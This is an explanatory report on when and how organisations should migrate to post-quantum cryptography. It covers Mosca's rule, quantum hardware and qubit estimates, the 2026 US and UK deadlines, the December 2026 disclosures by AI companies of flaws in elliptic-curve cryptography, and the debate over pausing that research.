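This difference is the reason for replacing key exchange before signatures. A US order of June 2026 sets deadlines in that sequence, a year apart (Goldberg and Voci, 2026, *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*). Waiting to replace signatures also has some value, because engineers may later have smaller and better-tested methods to choose from. According to a16z crypto, a cryptocurrency investor, one of the new standard signature methods produces signatures about 40 to 70 times larger than today's.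 Researchers also broke two other post-quantum candidates with ordinary computers late in the standards process.

The ten-year difference holds only if both migrations take equally long, but replacing signatures usually takes longer. Goldberg and Voci explain that browsers, servers and the organisations that vouch for websites' keys all have to upgrade together. A system also stays open to forgery as long as it accepts even one vulnerable key. If replacing signatures took ten years instead of seven, the start date would be the end of 2025, which has already passed.

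Some companies changed their priorities in 2026 as they came to expect the threat sooner. If the threat arrived in 2030 instead of 2035, a seven-year replacement of signatures should have started in 2023. SecureWorld's *Google Sets 2029 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* reports that Google's first priority is now authentication, the use of signatures to prove identity. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029* (2026), called authentication the "top priority". This is consistent with Mosca's rule because the migration of encryption had started earlier. Cloudflare (2026) reported that over 65 percent of the human traffic it handled already had post-quantum encryption.

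Long-lived devices are an exception to the usual sequence. A car or a power-station controller may check software updates with a key that the manufacturer built permanently into a chip. If such devices stay in use for 15 years and the last one with an old key must retire by the end of 2035, the manufacturer had to stop selling them by the end of 2020. If redesigning the chip takes three years, that work should have begun in 2017, even earlier than work on the ministry's encryption. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* handles these cases by replacing shelf life with the key's required lifetime.

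The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) tells buyers to prioritize such keys because replacing them later may mean replacing the hardware. Some chips also hold keys that let them prove which software they are running. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) doubts that manufacturers will replace these in time, and he has had to reassess a project that depended on them.

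### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows Z, so a single date can mislead. It is more useful to estimate how likely Z is to be less than X + Y. Even a small chance of an early attack can determine when to start, because being late may do far more harm than being early.

Suppose a company's secrets have a shelf life of two years and its migration takes three. The quantum computer will most likely arrive at the end of 2045, but there is some chance it will arrive at the end of 2032. If the company starts now, it will finish in 2029, and its last vulnerable secrets will expire in 2031. If it waits five years, it will finish in 2034 and lose $500 million if the computer arrives in 2032. Starting now costs $20 million more than waiting.

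| Chance of arrival in 2032 | Expected cost of starting now | Expected cost of waiting five years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $0 | Wait |
| 1% | $20 million | $5 million | Wait |
| 10% | $20 million | $50 million | Start now |

The most likely arrival date is 2045 in every row, which would leave the company 14 years to spare. A 10 percent chance of early arrival moves the average date by little more than a year, but it reverses the decision. Starting now and waiting cost the same when that chance is 4 percent. A company that waited could still migrate in time if it received a warning, but the warning would have to come by the end of 2027, five years before the machine's early arrival.

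Valsorda asks other engineers whether they are sure the machine will not exist in 2030, and he does not think a non-expert can put the chance below 1 percent. At the loss assumed in the table, a 1 percent chance is too low to justify starting now. It would be enough if the loss were above $2 billion, which is plausible for software that protects millions of people. So his argument is strong for the engineers he is addressing, but not equally strong for every small business.

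*GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats choosing a start date as a decision about when to stop waiting. Under this framework, the best policy is to start migrating once the probability that a quantum computer can break current encryption passes a threshold. Mosca's rule is the special case in which the computer's arrival date is certain. An official deadline therefore implies an acceptable level of risk. If a government stops using the old encryption in 2035 and its secrets must be kept for ten years, it accepts whatever chance there is that the computer arrives before 2045.

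Migration time can be uncertain too. Bitcoin relies on signatures to control who can spend its coins, and its users must agree on any change. Narula (2026), in *bitcoin and quantum computing*, calculates the risk by multiplying the chance that a quantum computer appears by a given date by the chance that Bitcoin has not upgraded by then. With a 10 percent chance of the machine by 2030 and, say, a 50 percent chance of no upgrade, the risk is 5 percent. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) modelled whether Bitcoin and Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, would upgrade before such a machine appears. If work starts in 2026, it finishes between about 2029 and 2031. In the scenarios it tried, migration failed only when work was delayed until about 2033 and the machine arrived early. That is reassuring about the engineering, but Narula doubts that Bitcoin's users agree on doing anything at all.

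### What the rule leaves out

Mosca's rule has no term for the cost of migration or the value of the secrets. It would give a restaurant's old bookings and the names of a country's spies the same start date if both had to stay secret for ten years. To decide which systems to protect first, an organisation with a limited budget has to estimate how much harm each exposure would do.

Methods that include money can still give different results. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites Baradziej's comparison of four approaches to timing, including Mosca's rule and an option-value model. Their advice differed because of how they represented the machine's arrival, how much they discounted future losses, and whether they counted the harm at the time of interception. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss of $100 million in nine years counts as about $70 million today. A model that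 counts the harm when the spy makes the copy would include the full $100 million.

The rule also assumes that the replacement will be secure. In *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, Hall describes a bet between Valsorda and another cryptographer, Matthew Green, on whether quantum computers will break today's encryption before mathematicians break its replacement. If the replacement is broken first, finishing the migration on time may not protect the secrets. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining the old and new key exchange methods, so that an attacker has to break both.

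Z can also depend on attacks that don't need a quantum computer. In December 2026 the NSA urged faster migration after AI companies told the US government about discoveries affecting some current cryptography. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list of suspect algorithms that ordinary computers can probably attack a widely used group of elliptic curves. If so, Z is much shorter for systems that use those curves than any quantum forecast implies. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for stronger alternatives. US officials said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

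### Whether anyone is storing the data

Recorded messages are at risk only if somebody keeps them. The NSA stated in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, but its announcement gave no examples. a16z crypto says that hostile states are "surely" doing so, also without evidence. In Tech Monitor, the founder of a company that sells quantum-safe encryption says that heads of Western intelligence agencies have warned of such attacks, but he has an obvious commercial interest. The public evidence fits better with another view in the same article, that large-scale harvesting is "a sensible working assumption".

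Intelligence agencies will keep encrypted messages they cannot yet read. In the Venona project, American codebreakers worked from 1943 to 1980 to decrypt stored Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. NSA rules that the *Guardian* published in 2013 let the agency keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking. These cases are good indirect evidence that agencies are now saving traffic to decrypt with a future quantum computer, but they do not show how much.

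The cost of storage would not stop a rich state from collecting internet traffic. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that storing one percent of a year's global traffic costs about $1.1 billion a year at commercial prices, and storing all of it about $107 billion. Collecting one percent of traffic for ten years would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion as the archive grew. These figures leave out the cost of intercepting the traffic, which could be large. Selective collection is far cheaper, since storing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs about $12,000 a year at the same prices.

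The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody is harvesting encrypted messages to read later, because passive interception leaves no trace and no one is publicly known to have a machine that could decrypt them. The costs of harvesting suggest that the most valuable messages are most at risk. An embassy should assume that someone is keeping its traffic, while a small shop can reasonably doubt that anyone would pay to store its customers' orders for ten years.

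## How the date of the encryption threat is estimated, and why deadlines moved

Mosca's rule requires an estimate of Z, the number of years until someone can break an organisation's old encryption. For quantum attacks, engineers estimate Z from two trends. Researchers keep finding ways to run the attack on a smaller machine, while hardware companies keep building larger and more reliable ones. The threat arrives when a machine is large and reliable enough to run the attack. Both trends moved quickly enough that several governments and companies brought their deadlines forward in 2026. In December, two AI companies disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in current encryption, a threat that no quantum forecast had covered.

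### The machine an attack needs

Most estimates concern RSA-2048, which uses a public number 2,048 binary digits long, or 617 decimal digits. Breaking it takes a quantum computer billions of operations, but even a good qubit fails about once in a thousand operations. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit and check the group for errors about a million times a second.

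The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the quality of the physical qubits. In the surface code, the best-studied scheme, a logical qubit of size d uses about 2d² physical qubits. By a common rule of thumb, its chance of failing in each round of checks is 0.1 × (p/0.01)^((d+1)/2), where p is the error rate of the physical operations.

Suppose an attack runs 1,400 logical qubits for five days. At a million rounds a second, that gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ chances to fail, so each logical qubit's chance of failure per round must be about 10⁻¹⁵ or less. If the error rate p is one in a thousand, d must be 27, and each logical qubit takes about 1,460 physical ones. If p is one in two thousand, a d of 21 is enough, and each takes about 880. Halving the error rate cuts the number of physical qubits by about 40 percent.

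In 2012 researchers thought breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish cryptographer Martin Ekerå cut the estimate to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (2019). In 2025 Gidney published a design that needs fewer than a million but takes up to a week. It uses a slower method of arithmetic, which needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead of about 6,200, and it stores idle logical qubits more densely. Gidney assumed the same hardware both times, so the twentyfold reduction came entirely from better methods and could not have been detected by tracking hardware alone.

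Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten on the same hardware. Two papers in March 2026 gave lower estimates by considering a different type of encryption or different hardware. Researchers at Google, with a co-author from the Ethereum Foundation, estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. A quantum computer needs fewer steps to break these keys because they are much shorter than RSA keys that are about as hard for ordinary computers to break.

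The other paper came from Oratomic, a company that plans to compute with single atoms held by lasers. Its researchers calculated that 10,000 atoms could be enough to run Shor's algorithm on real keys, and that 26,000 could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in a few days. RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times longer. The lasers can move atoms next to one another, which allows denser error correction than on a chip whose qubits connect only to their neighbours, but each round of error checks takes roughly a thousand times as long as on such a chip.

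| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Google (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 atoms | A few days |

Progress was less smooth than the table suggests, because the last two rows are for an easier target and the last row also assumes a different kind of machine.

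### The machines that exist

Existing machines are far smaller, and their makers count qubits in different ways. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* reports that the company Quantinuum demonstrated 94 logical qubits in March 2026. But that machine has only about 100 physical qubits, so each logical qubit has far weaker protection against errors than code-breaking requires. IBM plans to build a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029, about a seventh of what Gidney's design needs. It would run 100 million operations, but breaking RSA-2048 takes billions. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms in one array, more than half of Oratomic's minimum, but holding atoms in place is much easier than computing with them.

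A simple projection shows how sensitive the date is to the two trends. Suppose the best machine at the end of 2026 has 1,000 qubits of the right quality and an attack needs a million. The two would then meet in these years:

| | Machines double in size every year | Machines double in size every two years |
|---|---|---|
| The attack still needs a million qubits | 2036 | 2046 |
| The number needed halves every two years | 2033 | 2036 |

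None of these assumptions is extreme, yet they give dates 13 years apart. Published estimates also range from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s, according to The Quantum Insider. Real progress is less regular than these assumptions imply, because a company can fail for years to connect its chips, and a new method can suddenly halve the requirement.

### Surveys and sceptics

Mosca and Marco Piani regularly survey specialists for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. In the 2024 survey, they asked 32 people how likely it was that, by various dates, a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. Respondents chose ranges of likelihood, so the average chance within ten years is 19 percent on a cautious reading of those ranges and 34 percent on a generous one. The survey predates Gidney's 2025 paper and both papers from 2026, so the same people might well give higher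 figures now. But most of them work on quantum computing, and their estimates may be too high because people who expect the field to fail are less likely to work in it.

Government agencies have also shortened their estimates. *Post-Quantum Deadlines Are Likely About to Compress* (2026), an article by a quantum security consultant, reports that Germany's information security agency used to expect the threat in about 20 years and now expects it in 10 to 15. The article also quotes the head of IonQ, a quantum computer maker with a commercial interest in short estimates, who said in January 2026 that quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography within three years.

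Some scientists doubt that a large quantum computer will ever work. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that engineers would have to control an impossibly large number of continuously varying quantities. Most quantum physicists answer that error correction makes this unnecessary, because its checks turn small drifts into distinct errors that a computer can find and undo. The mathematician Gil Kalai expects noise to defeat error correction as machines grow. Google's 2024 experiment with its Willow chip is evidence against Kalai's view, since the error rate roughly halved each time the team enlarged the logical qubit. But the experiment involved only one logical qubit, and a code-breaking machine would need more than a thousand working together.

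Other sceptics point to how little quantum computers have factored. In a 2025 paper, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus reproduced the published quantum factoring records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a barking dog. Their point was that experimenters had chosen numbers with special properties that made them easy to factor. Gidney replied that factoring records are the wrong measure of progress. Factoring 21 takes more than a hundred times as many of the difficult two-qubit operations as factoring 15, so the records will barely grow until error correction works well, and could then grow very fast. If Gidney is right, an organisation that waits for quantum computers to factor larger numbers before starting its migration will get very little warning.

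The sceptics' case gives good reason to doubt any particular date, especially IonQ's three years, but less reason to delay a migration. As the earlier example of the company with two-year secrets showed, even a small chance of an early attack can justify starting. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supported the US plan to phase out the old encryption between 2030 and 2035 because he did not want security to depend on slow progress.

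### How the deadlines moved

US officials originally aimed to finish the migration by 2035. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that the NSA had set the same deadline for national security systems. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed discouraging RSA and elliptic curves from 2030 and ending their use after 2035. Britain set targets for organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, migrate the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035.

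In March 2026, Google set a 2029 deadline for migrating to post-quantum cryptography, citing faster progress in hardware, error correction and factoring estimates. Cloudflare adopted the same deadline in April, after the Google and Oratomic papers appeared, according to Goldberg and Voci.

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 22 June, requires federal agencies to use post-quantum cryptography for key establishment by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. These dates apply only to "high value assets" and "high impact systems", such as databases holding millions of personnel records. National security systems follow a separate NSA timetable. The order also calls for a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would require many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

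News reports have described the order inaccurately. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that it moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030, but the order gives signatures an extra year and sets no date for less sensitive systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish, but the text contains no such date. The order also appears under two numbers. It is Executive Order 14412 in the Federal Register (2026), the official journal, and 14409 in a copy from the White House.

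The order also does not define what it means to "transition" a system. Goldberg and Voci point out that an agency might add the new encryption and leave the old method switched on. An attacker who can interfere with the connection could then force both sides back to the old one.

| Who | Earlier date | Date at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, most sensitive civilian systems | 2035 | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures |
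| US national security systems | New purchases from January 2027, most systems between 2030 and 2033, everything by 2035 | Unchanged |
| Britain | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Unchanged |
| European Union | 2030 for high-risk uses, 2035 for medium-risk ones | Unchanged |
| Google | Later, no year given | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | Later, no year given | 2029 |
| Microsoft | 2033 | Unchanged |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 |

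Australia has the strictest national position. Its signals intelligence agency advises organisations to stop using all the old public-key methods by the end of 2030.

Moving the deadline for key establishment from 2035 to 2030 means that secrets with a ten-year shelf life are safe if a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives after 2040, rather than after 2045. By the survey's figures, there is still a considerable risk that one will arrive sooner.

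The Quantum Insider treats Google's choice of 2029 as a sign of what the company privately expects, because Google builds quantum computers itself. That is plausible, but Google also controls a browser, a phone system and a vast number of servers, so it can migrate more easily than a hospital can, and its early deadline may partly reflect that. The deadlines also influence one another, so ten organisations with the same deadline have not made ten separate forecasts. Cloudflare matched Google, governments read the same papers, and suppliers follow the governments they sell to. The consultant's article argues that organisations should follow these deadlines whatever they think of the physics, which is reasonable business advice, and adds that the engineering path to a code-breaking machine has not become any shorter.

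### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. In its guidance, it told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA allowed longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. It probably would not have done so if it thought RSA had failed altogether.

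Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Ma reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, went further and advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" could be at risk. The outside experts Geller consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) were calmer. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

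Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also called for "urgent action" on 2 December. The next day its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and saw no immediate threat. The prime minister's office took the same view, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

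Britain kept its timetable, but officials changed their tone. Whitehouse said of the deadlines, "These aren't optional." Some reports give the deadline for the most important systems as the end of 2030 and others as 2031, but both mean 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company, working separately, had discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and were bringing most of their own migration forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

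Some early reports wrongly connected the NSA's warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, an easy mistake because the two announcements came two days apart. Otto, for example, wrote on 2 December that the warning followed those papers. Matishak and Martin noticed the same day that the NSA had referred to several companies and had left its advice on lattice methods unchanged. Whitehouse said the next day that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and the joint statement confirmed that the weaknesses are unrelated to the papers. Readers who believed the early reports might have put off moving to the post-quantum standards, contrary to the NSA's advice.

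### What remains undisclosed

The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. They also have not disclosed how much computing power an attack would take, which matters most for setting a date because a mathematical weakness is an emergency only if it makes an attack practical. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method cut this to 2¹⁰⁰, a system performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years, but at 2⁷⁰ it would need only about 20 minutes.

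The *New York Times* reported on 7 December that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, as Valsorda had inferred from the NSA's list. Anthropic had known of it since at least October and OpenAI replicated it in November, according to Tangermann's summary of the *Times* report, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that the flaw affects a weaker version of the method and that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. These accounts rely on unnamed sources. If they are correct, Prince's advice to distrust all RSA and elliptic-curve systems was broader than the discovery, though sensible for a company that had to choose without knowing the details.

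*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. By this account, officials were warned privately months before outsiders knew that the timetable might have changed.

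### Whether to slow the research

The *New York Times* also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine later work to a small team coordinating with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It remains uncertain what the agency asked for.

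The case for a pause is that a discovery can be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Such a method is most dangerous before widely used systems have migrated, so each month of delay would leave fewer systems vulnerable.

The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in an essay for *Fortune* on 4 December. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Stopping legitimate researchers would therefore leave defenders without warning and would not stop adversaries. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in continuing the research, cited the essay in their joint statement. However, they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop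 their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The disagreement depends largely on how soon an adversary would find the weakness on its own. Suppose a country will finish its migration in five years without a warning and in three years with one. The table shows how many years an adversary would have to exploit the weakness.

| The adversary would find it alone after | No research | Research that stays secret | Research that the adversary steals at once |
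|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 years | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the adversary would need four years, the research reduces expected exposure only when the chance of theft is below one in three. If the adversary would need two years, the research helps if it isn't stolen and does no harm if it is.

Two companies reaching similar results within months suggests that a capable rival might not need long. That supports Goldwasser's view, but the evidence is weaker if OpenAI already knew there was a weakness to find. The *Times* account, in which OpenAI replicated the weakness, does not settle whether it did. The public warning may also have shortened the time a rival would need, because every government now knows there is something to find.

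The companies have already found the first weaknesses, so a pause now would affect only later discoveries. Some of those would add little to the warning, because the advice would still be to migrate. Others would show which systems to replace first, or reveal flaws in the replacements. Cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and the lattice papers came from the same kind of research. A pause on all cryptographic work would stop people testing the new standards just as the internet was adopting them. A short pause limited to work on practical attacks against the old methods would do much less harm, and the case for it is stronger.

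In March, the Google researchers withheld the detailed design of their elliptic-curve attack and published a zero-knowledge proof, which let others check the claim without learning the method. Goldwasser helped invent this technique. The joint statement included nothing comparable, so outsiders have to rely on the companies and on the government officials who have seen the evidence.

### One preparation for two threats

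Standards bodies spent years choosing post-quantum methods to protect against quantum computers. Those methods also protect against the weaknesses disclosed in December because they rest on different mathematics. NIST had published its first standards more than two years earlier, and Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI could bring their migration forward to 2027 because replacement methods already existed. If governments had waited for a quantum computer before developing them, the NSA would have had little to recommend when it gave its warning in December.

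Planners can allow for such surprises when they estimate the risk. In the earlier example, a company would lose $500 million if an attack came in 2032, and starting its migration at once made sense if the chance of an attack was above 4 percent. A company that put the chance of a quantum attack at 2 percent would wait. If it added a 3 percent chance of some other attack on the same encryption, the total would be about 5 percent and it would start. Nobody could justify 3 percent precisely, but leaving it out would mean assuming that the chance of another kind of attack was zero.

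The benefit was partly luck, because the models found flaws in a method that organisations were already planning to replace. A serious flaw in symmetric ciphers would have left the migration plans almost useless. A flaw in the lattice mathematics would have been worse, because banks and ministries would have been adopting the weaker method to meet the 2030 deadlines. In either case, any organisation would have needed a list of the encryption it used and the ability to change it quickly.

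## Carrying out an encryption migration

Mosca's rule depends heavily on Y, the number of years a migration takes. The best evidence for Y comes from two earlier migrations, away from the cipher DES and the hash function SHA-1. Both began long ago, and one is still unfinished.

### How long earlier replacements took

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher, became a US standard in 1977. It used 56-bit keys, so an attacker with enough hardware could try all 72 quadrillion of them. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. Volunteers pooling ordinary computers found one in 1997, and a year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. NIST ran an open competition for a successor, published the Advanced Encryption Standard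 (AES) in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005. By then many banks had moved to triple DES, which applies DES three times. NIST let agencies keep encrypting with triple DES until the end of 2023.

SHA-1 turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature covers the fingerprint instead of the whole document. If someone can make two documents with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed how to find such a pair with about 2,000 times less work than the designers intended. Nobody had enough computing power to carry out the attack until 2017, when researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. NIST has told agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

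| | DES | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Became a US standard | 1977 | 1995 |
| First serious published attack | 1993 | 2005 |
| First public demonstration | 1997 | 2017 |
| Standard replacement available | 2001 | 2002 |
| Retirement in US government | 2005 (triple DES: end of 2023) | End of 2030 |
| Years from attack to retirement | 12 (triple DES: 30) | 25 |

SHA-1's successor became a standard three years before the attack, so the delay was not due to the lack of a replacement. For years the attack harmed nobody, while websites that switched early risked losing visitors whose software could not read the new signatures. Then Microsoft in 2013 and Google in 2014 announced that their browsers would stop accepting SHA-1, and by early 2017 the main browsers had done so. Almost nine years passed before companies with power over the public web set a date for the switch, which then took only about three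 years.

The systems slowest to migrate from SHA-1 were mostly devices and formats that nobody could change remotely. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay had to ask for an exception because about 10,000 of its card terminals could not handle the newer signatures. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to software, appeared a few weeks after the 2005 attack on SHA-1 but had the function built into its design, and most Git projects still use it. Such delays can do harm. Researchers broke a related function, MD5, in 2004, and in 2012 analysts discovered spy software that had used the flaw to forge a Microsoft signature.

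The United States allows 11 years for the post-quantum migration, from the first standards in 2024 to the last systems in 2035. The move away from SHA-1 will have taken 28 years, from the release of its replacement to its retirement. That is how long the slowest users needed, so it would be a poor estimate of Y, the migration time, for a company that controls its own software. It would be a better estimate for a hospital or power company with thousands of old devices.

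### The order of the work

*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists the six steps in the NSA's December advisory. The first is to inventory where an organisation uses cryptography. Many US agencies cannot say with confidence what protects their systems today, according to experts cited in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Scanning software finds much of the cryptography in use, but it cannot detect some systems. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) explains that agencies must therefore also take an inventory by hand every year, looking up each piece of hardware and software.

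Managers then rank the systems, usually by how long their data must stay secret and how much harm exposure would do. They cannot follow that ranking exactly, because two systems can communicate only if both support the same encryption method. Many systems are designed to send nothing if they cannot set up an encrypted connection, so a ministry that upgraded its most sensitive database first might cut off every office that uses it.

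Some early steps are fairly easy. Browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, and version 1.3 can carry the new key exchange. An administrator may be able to turn on the new exchange by changing a setting.

Signatures take longer to migrate because they depend on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys. A browser accepts an authority's certificates because the browser's maker has installed the authority's public key, called a root of trust. An organisation must create an authority with post-quantum keys and install that authority's root key on every device that will rely on it before it can reissue certificates and re-sign its software.

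Firmware, the software built into a device, needs new signatures too. If the manufacturer can change the key that devices use to check updates, it should send out the new key while the old signature is still secure. Once attackers can forge that signature, they can send out their own updates and devices will accept them.

The last step is to deal with equipment that cannot be updated. Some devices have the old method fixed in a chip, and others lack the memory or speed for the new one. Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted by gHale, lists laptops, routers, firewalls and "the badge reader at the front door" as examples. An organisation can replace such a device, retire it or put it behind a gateway that handles the new encryption. The gateway should be close to the device, since the connection between them still has only the old protection.

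This old equipment often determines when the whole migration ends. Suppose an inventory takes one year. Work then starts on both the new certificates, which take two years, and the old equipment, which takes five years to replace because it needs a budget and a purchasing contract. The migration takes six years. Finishing the certificates a year sooner would not shorten it, but finding the old equipment six months sooner would shorten it by six months.

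### What US agencies must do

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), which the director of the White House budget office issued two days after the president's June order. It gave them 120 days, until 22 October, to submit a plan with a timetable, a cost estimate and named responsible officials. The migration has five phases, and agencies must support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030.

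| Phase | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | Inventory, risk assessment and planning |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Pilot projects and early migrations |
| 3 | 2028–2030 | New key establishment on priority systems |
| 4 | 2031 | New signatures on priority systems |
| 5 | By 2035 | Everything else, depending on risk and on what suppliers offer |

The 2035 date that some news reports attributed to the president's order is therefore in the memorandum.

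Priority systems include those holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030. The budget office's earlier rule used 2035, so a file that will stop being sensitive in 2032 is now a priority. Such a cut-off only roughly ranks data by shelf life, because it groups that file with one that must stay secret until 2070. Agencies have to separate the two themselves.

The latest public estimate of the federal cost, made in 2024, is $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars for priority civilian systems between 2025 and 2035. The Quantum Insider's *The Financial Impact of Delaying PQC Migration* (2026) was still citing it in May. The estimate excludes the military and the intelligence agencies, and the Office of Management and Budget called it rough. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3259, Post Quantum Cybersecurity Standards Act* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, $104 million over 2026 to 2031, which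 covers only the cost of that bill.

The $7.1 billion estimate is probably too low for the new deadlines, since a significant part of it is for replacing equipment that cannot be updated. An agency that replaces its routers every eight years, an equal number each year, would have replaced them all through normal purchases over the original 11 years. Between July 2026 and the end of 2030, it would replace only 56 percent that way and would have to buy the rest early. The plans due from agencies in October should contain better figures.

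### Certified products and the word "immediate"

Federal agencies generally need cryptographic products that a laboratory has tested and NIST has certified. In its 2024 report, the budget office acknowledged that more products were waiting than the programme could handle. Keyfactor, which sells certificate software, estimates in *FIPS 140-3* that the process takes 18 to 30 months. At that pace, a product that entered the queue in December 2026 would be certified between June 2028 and June 2029, leaving agencies 18 to 30 months to install it before the end of 2030. Certificates under the previous testing standard could no longer be used for new purchases after September 2026, so suppliers also need new ones for their older products.

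The evidence on whether the queue is getting faster is mixed. Geomys, which maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, reported that the queue had "moved unusually fast" and that fewer than 40 products were ahead of its own. But this report covers only one developer's experience of one stage, and NIST can still ask for more documents afterwards.

Some of the equipment agencies need is not yet widely sold with post-quantum protection. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published a list of product categories in January. According to PQShield's *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC*, cloud services, chat software and disk encryption were widely available, often with the new key exchange but without full support for the new signatures. Routers, firewalls and certificate authorities were still in transition. Agencies will therefore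 have trouble buying the products the certificate step requires.

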